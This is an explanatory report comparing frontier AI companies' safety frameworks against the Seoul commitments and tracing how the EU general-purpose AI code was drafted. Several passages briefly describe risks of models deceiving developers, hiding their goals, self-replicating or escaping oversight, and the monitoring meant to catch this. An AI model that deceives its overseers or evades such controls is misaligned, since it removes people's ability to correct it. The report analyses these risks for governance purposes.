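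The United States and Britain did not sign even this statement. Eleven of the twenty Seoul signatories are based in the United States, and Britain had brokered the commitments with South Korea. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions of national security. China, France, South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, where the other nine companies are based, all signed.

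### The governments' own deadline

On 22 May 2024, a day after the companies made their pledge, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative agreed to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Before the Paris summit, they planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without appropriate safeguards. They would also define the capabilities that could create such risks.

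The ministers described two of those capabilities. One was giving non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, meaningful help in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model's ability or tendency to escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They suggested judging the risk by a model's capabilities, safeguards, likely misuse and setting, much as the companies had done. China attended the summit but did not sign this statement.

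Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said in the UK government's press release that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and governments would set the thresholds at which risks become severe. If that had worked, outsiders could have checked whether a company's threshold was too lax by comparing it with a government's.

In their statement, the ministers set out only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit, which a set of rough drafts would have satisfied. The press release went further and presented this as a first agreement to develop shared thresholds.

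Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) report in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, had started working groups and asked for public comments on risk thresholds. Yet in a consultation report in January 2025, a month before the summit, The Future Society, another non-profit, and its partners were still urging participants to add concrete thresholds to the companies' voluntary pledges.

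Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, held a roundtable and a workshop in late 2024 and then published their own recommendations. Their paper shows why setting thresholds was hard. Estimates of the likelihood of a rare catastrophe rest on debatable assumptions and tend to span a range too wide to be much use for this purpose. Capabilities are easier to test but are an imperfect proxy for risk. There was also no agreement on which harms to include. The first draft covered only malicious uses that depend on a model's capabilities, but after the workshop the team added wider harms such as mass discrimination and economic disruption. The paper offers a template for setting thresholds but does not draw explicit red lines.

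These difficulties explain why governments had no finished thresholds by February 2025. But ministers had aimed only to have proposals for the summit to consider, and the difficulties don't explain why there were none. The more likely reason is political, since the hosts had shifted the summit's focus away from severe risks and a new American administration had little interest in joint rules. The closing statement contains no thresholds, does not mention the plan to develop them and sets no new date.

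Companies were therefore still setting their thresholds alone, with no international agreement to align them with.

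## What the published frameworks commit companies to

Because there were no official thresholds to adopt, each of the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by December 2025 worked out its own. The frameworks still have much in common. METR compared them that month on nine elements. The first seven concern the if-then promise and the testing behind it, and the last two concern how a company supervises and revises its own rules.

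| Element | Frameworks that include it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | – |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
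| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | – |
| Plans to update the framework | 12 | – |

METR counted the companies that addressed each subject, regardless of how much they promised. For example, it counted both G42 and NVIDIA as having conditions for halting development. G42 says it must pause further work on a model's capabilities if it cannot reach the required level of security, while NVIDIA mentions only "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", without specifying when that would be. OpenAI says it will stop developing a model at its highest level, "Critical", until it has specified adequate safeguards, but its chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions and can accept whatever risk remains.

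The companies' frameworks mostly cover the same risks, and nearly all include biological weapons and cyberattacks. The next most common risk is a model that automates AI research, because it could improve other dangerous capabilities faster than people could keep up. Meta and G42 do not treat this as a separate category. Google DeepMind adds manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend).

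The frameworks differ more on testing. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will do badly on a test of those questions even if it is able to answer them, and anyone who steals its weights may be able to remove the refusals. OpenAI therefore tests versions that almost never refuse, and it treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do. Five companies make no comparable promise, so a low score from one of them could simply mean the test was weak.

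Testing schedules also vary. Naver aims to test for loss of control every quarter, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. Microsoft repeats its preliminary tests at least every six months. Magic promised a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities only after one of its models passed 50% on a public coding benchmark. This is a sensible way for a start-up to save resources if coding skill is a good warning sign for those capabilities.

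Google DeepMind matches each capability threshold with a security level on a scale from RAND, an American think tank. Google DeepMind recommends level 2 for a model that crosses its biological weapons threshold and level 4 for one that can fully automate AI research, but adds that the whole field would have to adopt level 4. Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which allows it to weigh the cost of security against the danger of theft.

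### Three thresholds for biological weapons

Companies define their thresholds differently, as paragraph II allows. For biological weapons, OpenAI's threshold depends on the model's capabilities, Google DeepMind's on expected harm and xAI's on how well its safeguards work. The table gives the versions of the frameworks in force in December 2025.

| | OpenAI ("High" level) | Google DeepMind | xAI |
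|---|---|---|---|
| What the company measures | Whether the model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Whether the model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | How often the model answers restricted biology and chemistry questions |
| Compared with | The tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI | Nothing, as the limit is a fixed rate |
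| Condition for release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | An internal body accepts a written case that the safeguards are adequate | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |

Suppose a model can talk a biology student through making a known pathogen, but refuses 97 of every 100 questions on the subject. OpenAI would class the model as High because of what it can do, and would then have to judge whether the refusals were good enough. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much extra harm the help would cause, which depends partly on how many people would try and how far they would get. It might conclude that the model was below the threshold. The model would pass at xAI because it answers only 3 in 100 questions, which is under the company's limit, even though a patient attacker might get an answer by rephrasing the question many times.

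xAI's rule is the most precise of the three, but it measures the model's manners rather than its knowledge. OpenAI's rule deals more directly with the danger, but two honest testers could disagree about what counts as "meaningful" help. Outsiders would struggle to check either one, because xAI's set of questions is internal and OpenAI makes the judgement itself.

The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI's is fixed at 2021. Amazon asks whether its model offers more than other publicly available research and tools, and Meta stops development only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a competitor carelessly releases a model that can help make a pathogen, the same capability in Amazon's or Meta's models may no longer add anything new and so fall below their thresholds.

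*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found a related clause in Anthropic's policy of May 2025. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, although it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Some researchers fear such clauses let standards fall across the industry without any one company deciding to lower them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has answered that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. Both points are fair and suggest that a company can't solve this problem by redrafting its own framework.

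### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. These came from an earlier paper by several of the same people, which adapts risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking to advanced AI. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

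- risk identification: how a company finds dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet
- risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and what measurements would show that it has reached the limit
- risk treatment: its safeguards, its security and its checks that they work
- risk governance: who decides, who can object and who audits

For each criterion, a company received one of seven scores from 0% (not mentioned) through 25% (partly addressed) and 50% (moderately addressed) to 100%. Companies scored lower for writing "may" than for writing "will". One criterion is whether the company describes the most risk it will accept in each area. Meta scored 75% because it lists specific catastrophes that it must prevent. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the term.

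One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency. The team combined the scores into averages weighted by its own judgment of each criterion's importance, and published the reasoning and quotations behind every score.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
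| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
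| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best of all twelve combined | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The last row is for an imaginary company that copied the highest-scoring provision on each criterion. With the usual weights, it would score 54%, three times the median. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five that the team considered the most advanced developers earned the highest score. G42, for example, is the only company with a dedicated management committee for AI risk. Smaller companies may find such promises easier to make because they face less pressure to carry them out.

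Nearly all the frameworks share some gaps. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for looking for dangers not already on their lists, and the other three scored at most 10%. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, because companies mostly describe research they hope to do. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

No company states both the severity and the probability of the harm it will accept, as in "less than a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage". OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI defines it as more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company says how likely such harm would have to be before it held back a model.

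Stelling and colleagues also report that no company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a minimum refusal rate. However, xAI's limit of 1 in 20 appears to be such a standard. They may have counted it under another criterion, but the discrepancy shows that findings can depend heavily on how provisions are classified.

### What the scores leave out

SaferAI scored documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. A cautious company with a short framework would score badly. A company can also fail to do what it wrote. The paper's example is xAI, which had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A company can also earn points for having a process even if the process is poor, for example by setting a clear threshold that is far too high.

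SaferAI has a stake in the ranking because it helped G42 write its framework, which came third, and helped create the benchmark. It discloses its role at G42 and publishes its reasoning, so readers can check the result. The ranking also depends on what a rater chooses to count. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a scorecard based on a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The gap between 34% and 8% probably reflects a real difference, but a gap of a few points does not.

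The main argument in the companies' defence is that the field is young. Airlines and nuclear operators learned from decades of accidents, while nobody yet knows how to calculate the chance that a model will help cause an epidemic. Stelling and colleagues largely accept this. They call their benchmark aspirational and say that low scores may be natural at this stage. They also recognise that vague language can suit a framework meant to help a company learn, since a rigid rule written too early may be wrong.

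This defence works well for risk analysis, where the best provisions from all twelve companies add up to only 39%. It is much weaker for governance, because banks have long had risk officers and internal auditors, and a company does not need a new science of AI to appoint them. Youth may explain much of the gap between 54% and 100%, but it explains the gap between 18% and 54% poorly, because at least one competitor has already written down each of the missing provisions. The companies might reply that a provision that suits G42 would not suit OpenAI, which the study can't rule out.

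The defence also depends on what the frameworks are for, since flexible wording does little harm in a company's working notes but makes a public promise hard to enforce. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the current frameworks are better suited to internal experimentation than to holding companies to account.

### Ratings in 2026

SaferAI's scores changed little during 2025. An earlier round that year gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, all within two percentage points of the later figures. The study covers Anthropic's policy before its major revision in February 2026.

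The Future of Life Institute's expert panel graded companies' safety frameworks in the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, and again in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |

The scores changed only slightly, some up and some down. Some of the change may come from the panel, which lost two members and gained one between editions. The institute also grades more than the published documents. It gave Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) a D- in both editions even though the company had no published framework, and explained that the grade mostly reflected Chinese regulation.

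The panel judges frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI and reached a similar view. In July the Future of Life Institute wrote that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks but that these had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules on who decides. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a review from November 2026, is more optimistic and describes companies as moving from principles towards specific requirements in testing and deployment. The two views are compatible, since a company can write more detailed rules and still keep the power to override them.

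### Which Seoul paragraphs the frameworks meet

A framework can score badly with SaferAI and still satisfy the Seoul commitments, which require much less. The companies did best on safeguards. All twelve describe protections for deployed models, and eleven describe security for their weights. Together these cover most of what paragraph III requires. Nine say when they will test their models, so most also meet the main requirement of paragraph I, which is to assess models before release.

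Companies have only half met Paragraph II. Most have thresholds, but they were also supposed to explain how they chose them and to seek input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate. Stelling and colleagues found no company that documents how it decides what level of risk to accept. Almost every company scored zero for outside guidance on that decision. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 10%, for mentioning research and industry forums.

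Under Paragraph IV, companies commit not to develop or deploy a model if they can't reduce the risk enough. METR counts only six frameworks with conditions for halting both development and deployment: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Even some of these allow exceptions. Google DeepMind, for example, can accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what other developers apply to similar models. This is the most serious shortfall, because the promise to stop was what set the Seoul commitments apart from the White House pledges.

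Paragraph V is mainly about continued investment, which is hard to judge from a framework, though all twelve companies plan to update theirs. The frameworks meet paragraph VI better than SaferAI's governance scores suggest, because the absence of auditors and risk officers lowered those scores and the paragraph does not require either. It requires companies to assign roles and responsibilities, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model.

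Transparency under paragraph VII is uneven. Anthropic promised to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protection than the company's standard safeguards, and G42 promised to give the United Arab Emirates government more detailed information than it publishes. Seven companies scored 25% or less for sharing information with governments and other companies.

The frameworks are weakest on paragraph VIII, which asks companies to explain how, if at all, outsiders help check their work. G42 commits to annual external audits. Anthropic committed to a review about once a year, covering only whether it had followed its own procedures. OpenAI will bring in outside testers if it thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available. None of the twelve companies promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

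## How companies revised their frameworks before the EU code, 2024 to mid-2025

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose safety frameworks predate the Seoul commitments, all rewrote them within a year of the summit. By the time the code appeared on 10 July 2025, they had issued five new versions:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, versions 2.0 (15 October 2024), 2.1 (31 March 2025) and 2.2 (14 May 2025)
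- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 2.0 (4 February 2025)
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (15 April 2025)

The other nine companies with frameworks published their first versions or drafts during these months.

Anthropic and OpenAI both counted their frameworks towards the Seoul commitments, Anthropic in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and OpenAI (2025) in a progress update just before the Paris summit. Under the pledge, a company revising its framework still has to keep risks within its thresholds, and it has to explain its changes publicly.

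### Self-replication and automated research

All three companies relaxed their rules on models that can copy themselves and keep running without human help. Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards for models with this ability. In version 2.0, the ability is only a "checkpoint", at which Anthropic tests the model further and speeds up its preparations. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated a model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" as Critical, and OpenAI had to reduce the risk before developing it further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes self-replication a "research category", which OpenAI studies without setting a threshold. Google DeepMind's first framework covered autonomy, according to AGORA's database entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, but METR does not list autonomy among the risks in version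 2.0.

Anthropic said it had chosen its original trigger while still working out the threats. It now believed that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard", the third of its AI Safety Levels. OpenAI thought the threat was not yet understood well enough to track closely. Both companies may be right, but ministers at Seoul had given unauthorised copying as an example of one of the two dangerous capabilities they described. Google DeepMind (2025) did not list dropping autonomy among the three key updates it announced.

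Google DeepMind added deceptive alignment to its framework, with two levels for the risk that a model hides its real goals from its developers. The Decoder reports that automated monitoring can deal with simple deception, while Google DeepMind is still researching defences against more complex deception. The higher level therefore has no proven safeguard, though admitting this is more useful than leaving the risk out.

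Thresholds for automated AI research became more detailed. In version 2.0, Anthropic added one that a model could reach either by doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic estimated that the computing power used to train frontier models had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, that better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and that improvements after training added a factor of 3, which together make about 35-fold a year. A model meets the acceleration test if it causes two years of progress at that rate in one year, a gain of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. This figure is rough because the factor of 3 is an informal estimate. Version 2.1 made the two tests separate thresholds.

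In 2025, OpenAI raised its Critical threshold for the same risk. The 2023 threshold covered any model that could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding a way to double computing efficiency. To reach the 2025 threshold, a model has to be a superhuman research scientist, or has to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

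### Weapons and persuasion

Anthropic's original weapons threshold concerned help for people with a basic scientific education. Version 2.1 of its framework added a second threshold, for help to state programmes. A model reaches this second threshold if it enables a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

OpenAI made its weapons threshold harder to reach and its cybersecurity threshold easier to reach. In 2023, a model reached the High level for weapons if it helped an expert develop a new threat or helped someone with basic training create a known one. Now only help for novices counts at High, while help for experts counts only at Critical, and only if the new threat is "highly dangerous". In cybersecurity, a model used to reach Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". Now it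 only has to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a less capable model can trigger the strictest rules.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, the danger that a model could swing elections or talk people into acting against their own interests. Under version 2, it tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria, but did not specify which one it failed. It also concluded that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It now relies on rules against using its products for political campaigning and on investigations of misuse.

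*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) includes objections to the decision from several researchers. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might give risks lower priority just as their models came closer to posing them. An anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI thought the decision was reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer risk than help with weapons.

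The researcher has a point about testing, but OpenAI could have put persuasion in its research categories and kept working on a test. It had just created those categories for risks that it could not yet measure rigorously. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons there because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information.

### Testing schedules and methods

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presents version 2.0 as "a more flexible and nuanced approach". The flexibility is clearest in the testing rules. Anthropic used to run its full tests at least every three months. Under version 2.0, it runs them after six months of improvements to a model, or when "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) has grown fourfold. It said the old schedule had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations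 over more comprehensive testing".

In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had not fully followed its old rules. It finished its latest tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and those in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and better compliance tracking. It doubled the interval between tests and dropped the fixed margin, arguing that the science was too immature to set one with confidence. The disclosure is unusually candid and gives the kind of explanation the Seoul commitments ask for, but it also shows how easily a company can relax a rule after missing it.

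Version 2.0 was stricter in one respect, because Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could make the case that the model was far enough below it. But Anthropic no longer fixed the tests in advance, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the case was convincing.

In 2023, OpenAI promised to repeat its tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework has no such trigger. OpenAI tests models before deployment, including some significant systems for internal use only, but whether it tests them earlier depends on how dangerous it expects them to be.

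Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, those given extra training for a particular purpose, but he was otherwise glad to see the update. The documents support his complaint. In 2023, OpenAI promised to test models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, while version 2 of its framework mentions such testing mainly as an example of what to do before releasing a model's weights. OpenAI also dropped a promise that independent third parties would audit its results, and kept only outside testing at its own discretion. It gave lower priority to safety drills, previously recommended at least once a year, in favour of continuous testing.

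### Safeguards and security

OpenAI dropped its rule that it would deploy a model only if the model scored "medium" or below after safeguards. It can now deploy a model with High capabilities if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Under the old rule, OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous abilities once safeguards had brought the score down, so Goldman and Kahn overstated the change when they presented it as a new willingness to release high-risk models.

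OpenAI did change how it judges the safeguards. It used to rerun the same tests on the protected model, a method it now calls "flawed", and it now assesses each safeguard separately. That is probably better, because a model that refuses to answer in a test may still answer a determined attacker. But a company can more easily argue that it has "sufficiently" reduced a risk than that a model qualifies for a particular grade.

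OpenAI also wrote much more about misaligned models. The first version had one sentence on the subject, which asked for "dependable evidence" that a model would not start critically dangerous tasks on its own. Version 2 lists possible safeguards, such as having another AI monitor the model's actions, and requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model at the High level in cybersecurity. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* faults the old sentence for giving no way to tell whether a model met it, and the new list for treating tests of a model's behaviour as potentially sufficient evidence of alignment.

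Google DeepMind introduced its recommended security levels in version 2.0. Anthropic revised its ASL-3 requirements to state what its defences should achieve instead of listing particular measures. It also stopped promising that ASL-2, its standard for less capable models, would protect against distillation, in which an outsider trains a copy on a model's answers. It reasoned that models at that level had not reached dangerous capabilities.

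Anthropic made its most disputed security change in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights. In version 2.0, those attackers included employees, except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded "sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders".

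Anthropic called the revision minor. Critics objected that it had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. They also pointed out that the exclusion covers employees with access to systems that process the weights, and that outsiders don't know how many people that is. When Anthropic announced the ASL-3 protections, it said it had adopted them as a precaution, before it was sure that Opus 4 needed them. If Opus 4 did not need them, the exclusion did little immediate harm, but it still weakened the standard for later models that would.

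The capability threshold did not change. A company can therefore weaken the safeguards that make crossing a threshold acceptable and still pass a simple check of whether it kept its thresholds.

### What happens if a rival is careless

In a footnote to version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, kept in version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival without equivalent safeguards posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, under which it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" if a rival developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable protection.

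| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A rival has passed a threshold or soon will | OpenAI has "rigorously" confirmed that a rival has developed or released such a system |
| Limit on added risk | None stated, but Anthropic expects its own contribution to be small | No meaningful increase in the overall risk of severe harm |
| Minimum safeguards | None stated | More protective than the rival's |
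| What the company must do | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | Announce the change and share evidence that its safeguards are still stronger |

OpenAI's clause is the narrower of the two. Goldman and Kahn simplified it when they wrote that OpenAI might release a "critical risk" model if a rival already had, since the clause lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards but not drop them. But OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentioned only a "high-risk system", so readers would not have learned from it that the clause also covers Critical ones.

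Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded to the update by warning that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause to mean that none of the company's safety promises were "carved in stone". OpenAI had included its minimum to avoid a race to the bottom. The minimum helps, but it depends on the safeguards of the least careful rival. If that rival has almost none, OpenAI could weaken its own considerably and still be ahead, provided it judged that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

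OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. That is an ordinary judgement about one release, and OpenAI does not have to announce that a competitor's behaviour affected it.

The Seoul commitments make no exception for cases where a company's rivals are careless. But a company that defines its threshold by the risk it adds, as paragraph II allows, could reach much the same result as these clauses.

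### Changes that companies did not fully explain

In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped a 2023 commitment to define the tests for each safety level before training models that needed the level below. In the March 2025 entry of version 2.2's changelog, Anthropic explained that this would add "unnecessary complexity" because thresholds don't fall neatly into levels. It committed instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In the summary in its public log, Anthropic mentioned the new commitment but not the one it replaced.

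Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the change when Claude Opus 4 came out. The outlet later clarified that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the policy's changelog, did discuss it. In Anthropic's defence, version 2.1 had defined a higher weapons threshold before the launch, which was part of the purpose of the old promise. But the threshold only described a dangerous ability, and Anthropic had promised to define the tests for it. Anthropic explained its decision publicly, though only people who read the changelog would have found the explanation.

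OpenAI's change log lists twelve changes, many with reasons. It does not mention the end of the compute trigger, the weaker promise on audits, the loss of routine tests on fine-tuned models or the narrower High threshold for weapons. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI noted that models were improving without as much training as before. That may be why it dropped the compute trigger, but it did not say so. Readers could find these unlisted changes only by comparing the two versions line by line, which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul duty to explain changes.

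### Stricter, looser or clearer

| Change | Label | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0: self-replication becomes a checkpoint | Looser | Reaching it no longer triggers safeguards automatically |
| Anthropic 2.0: threshold for automated AI research | Stricter | New trigger for safeguards |
| Anthropic 2.0: full tests every six months, not three | Looser | Longer gaps between tests |
| Anthropic 2.0: positive case that a model is below its thresholds | Stricter | Doubt counts as crossing |
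| Anthropic 2.1: threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Stricter | New trigger for safeguards |
| Anthropic 2.1: research threshold split in two | Clarification | Same two tests, now separate |
| Anthropic 2.1: no duty to define the next level's tests early | Looser | Removes a deadline |
| Anthropic 2.2: more insiders excluded | Looser | Security standard covers fewer thieves |
| Google DeepMind 2.0: deceptive alignment | Stricter | New risk with its own levels |
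| Google DeepMind 2.0: autonomy no longer listed | Looser | Removes a risk area |
| Google DeepMind 2.0: security levels matched to thresholds | Clarification | Recommended, not required |
| OpenAI 2: persuasion, nuclear weapons and self-replication no longer tracked | Looser | No thresholds for these risks |
| OpenAI 2: "medium" limit replaced | Looser | Judgement instead of a grade |
| OpenAI 2: lower Critical threshold for cyberattacks | Stricter | Less capable models reach it |
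| OpenAI 2: safeguards against misaligned models | Stricter | Required for some internal use |
| OpenAI 2: compute trigger and promised audits removed | Looser | More testing at OpenAI's discretion |
| Anthropic 2.0 and OpenAI 2: clauses on rivals | Looser | Safeguards can fall because of what others do |

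## How the EU code was drafted, and what it took from Seoul

While Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were revising their frameworks, thirteen independent experts were writing the EU code. They produced three public drafts before the European Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. Comparing the drafts helps show which parts of the code came from the AI Act, company frameworks and the Seoul commitments.

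### Thirteen experts and a short deadline

The AI Office chose five chairs and eight vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests. One working group covered transparency and copyright, which concern all providers of general-purpose models. Three others, on risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance, wrote what became the Safety and Security chapter. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired them.

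The dates and totals below come from three European Commission publications: the chairs' opening statement to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and the announcements *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) and *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.

| Step | Date | Written responses |
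|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | Closed September 2024 | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 336 |
| Third draft | March 2025 | Comments open until 30 March |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | – |

Nearly a thousand stakeholders took part and had two weeks to send written comments on the first draft, according to *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. Providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, who met separately with representatives of the member states and the European Parliament.

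The chairs had only three weeks between the first deadline for comments and the second draft. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they warned that they might not have got to the passages they had left unchanged. An unchanged clause in that draft therefore doesn't show that the chairs had considered and rejected objections to it.

The final text came ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 and about three weeks before the duties it explains began to apply. The chairs say drafting took nine months, counting from their appointment. The policy brief *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) gives eleven months, probably because it includes the opening consultation.

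### Nineteen commitments, then sixteen, then ten

Over seven months, the number of commitments for models with systemic risk fell from nineteen in the second draft to sixteen in the third and ten in the final chapter.

The second draft also divided its commitments into measures, many of which had "key performance indicators" for tracking compliance. The chairs dropped these indicators in the third draft because they thought companies could satisfy some of them without achieving the measure's purpose, and because some stakeholders had mistaken them for compulsory rules.

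Most of the missing commitments moved to other parts of the text. For the third draft, the chairs put the list of risks in an appendix and merged the commitments on collecting evidence and on deciding whether to proceed into neighbouring ones. Six more lost their own headings in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*: assessment over a model's life cycle, reviews of the framework, outside assessors, protection from retaliation, notifications and public transparency. Five of these six still have working provisions elsewhere in the chapter, so the chairs cut less than the number of missing commitments suggests.

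Protection for whistleblowers shrank as the code was drafted. It had its own commitment in the second draft. In the third, companies promised not to retaliate against workers who gave the authorities information about systemic risks, and to tell workers at least once a year about an AI Office mailbox for such information, if one existed. In the final chapter, not retaliating is only one example of what may indicate a "healthy risk culture", and a company could point to other signs instead. Prović writes that the final text only refers to the existing EU whistleblower directive. This slightly understates what is left, but Prović's more important point is that the directive probably wouldn't protect employees in the United States.

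### The list of systemic risks

The third draft required every company to assess four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The chairs thought some of the risks they had left off this list were serious but better handled by other parts of the AI Act, or by EU laws on data protection and online platforms. Discrimination, privacy and harm to democratic processes appeared only on a second list, "for potential consideration". A company had to assess one of these only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose such a systemic risk, and if the risk was specific to the model's advanced capabilities.

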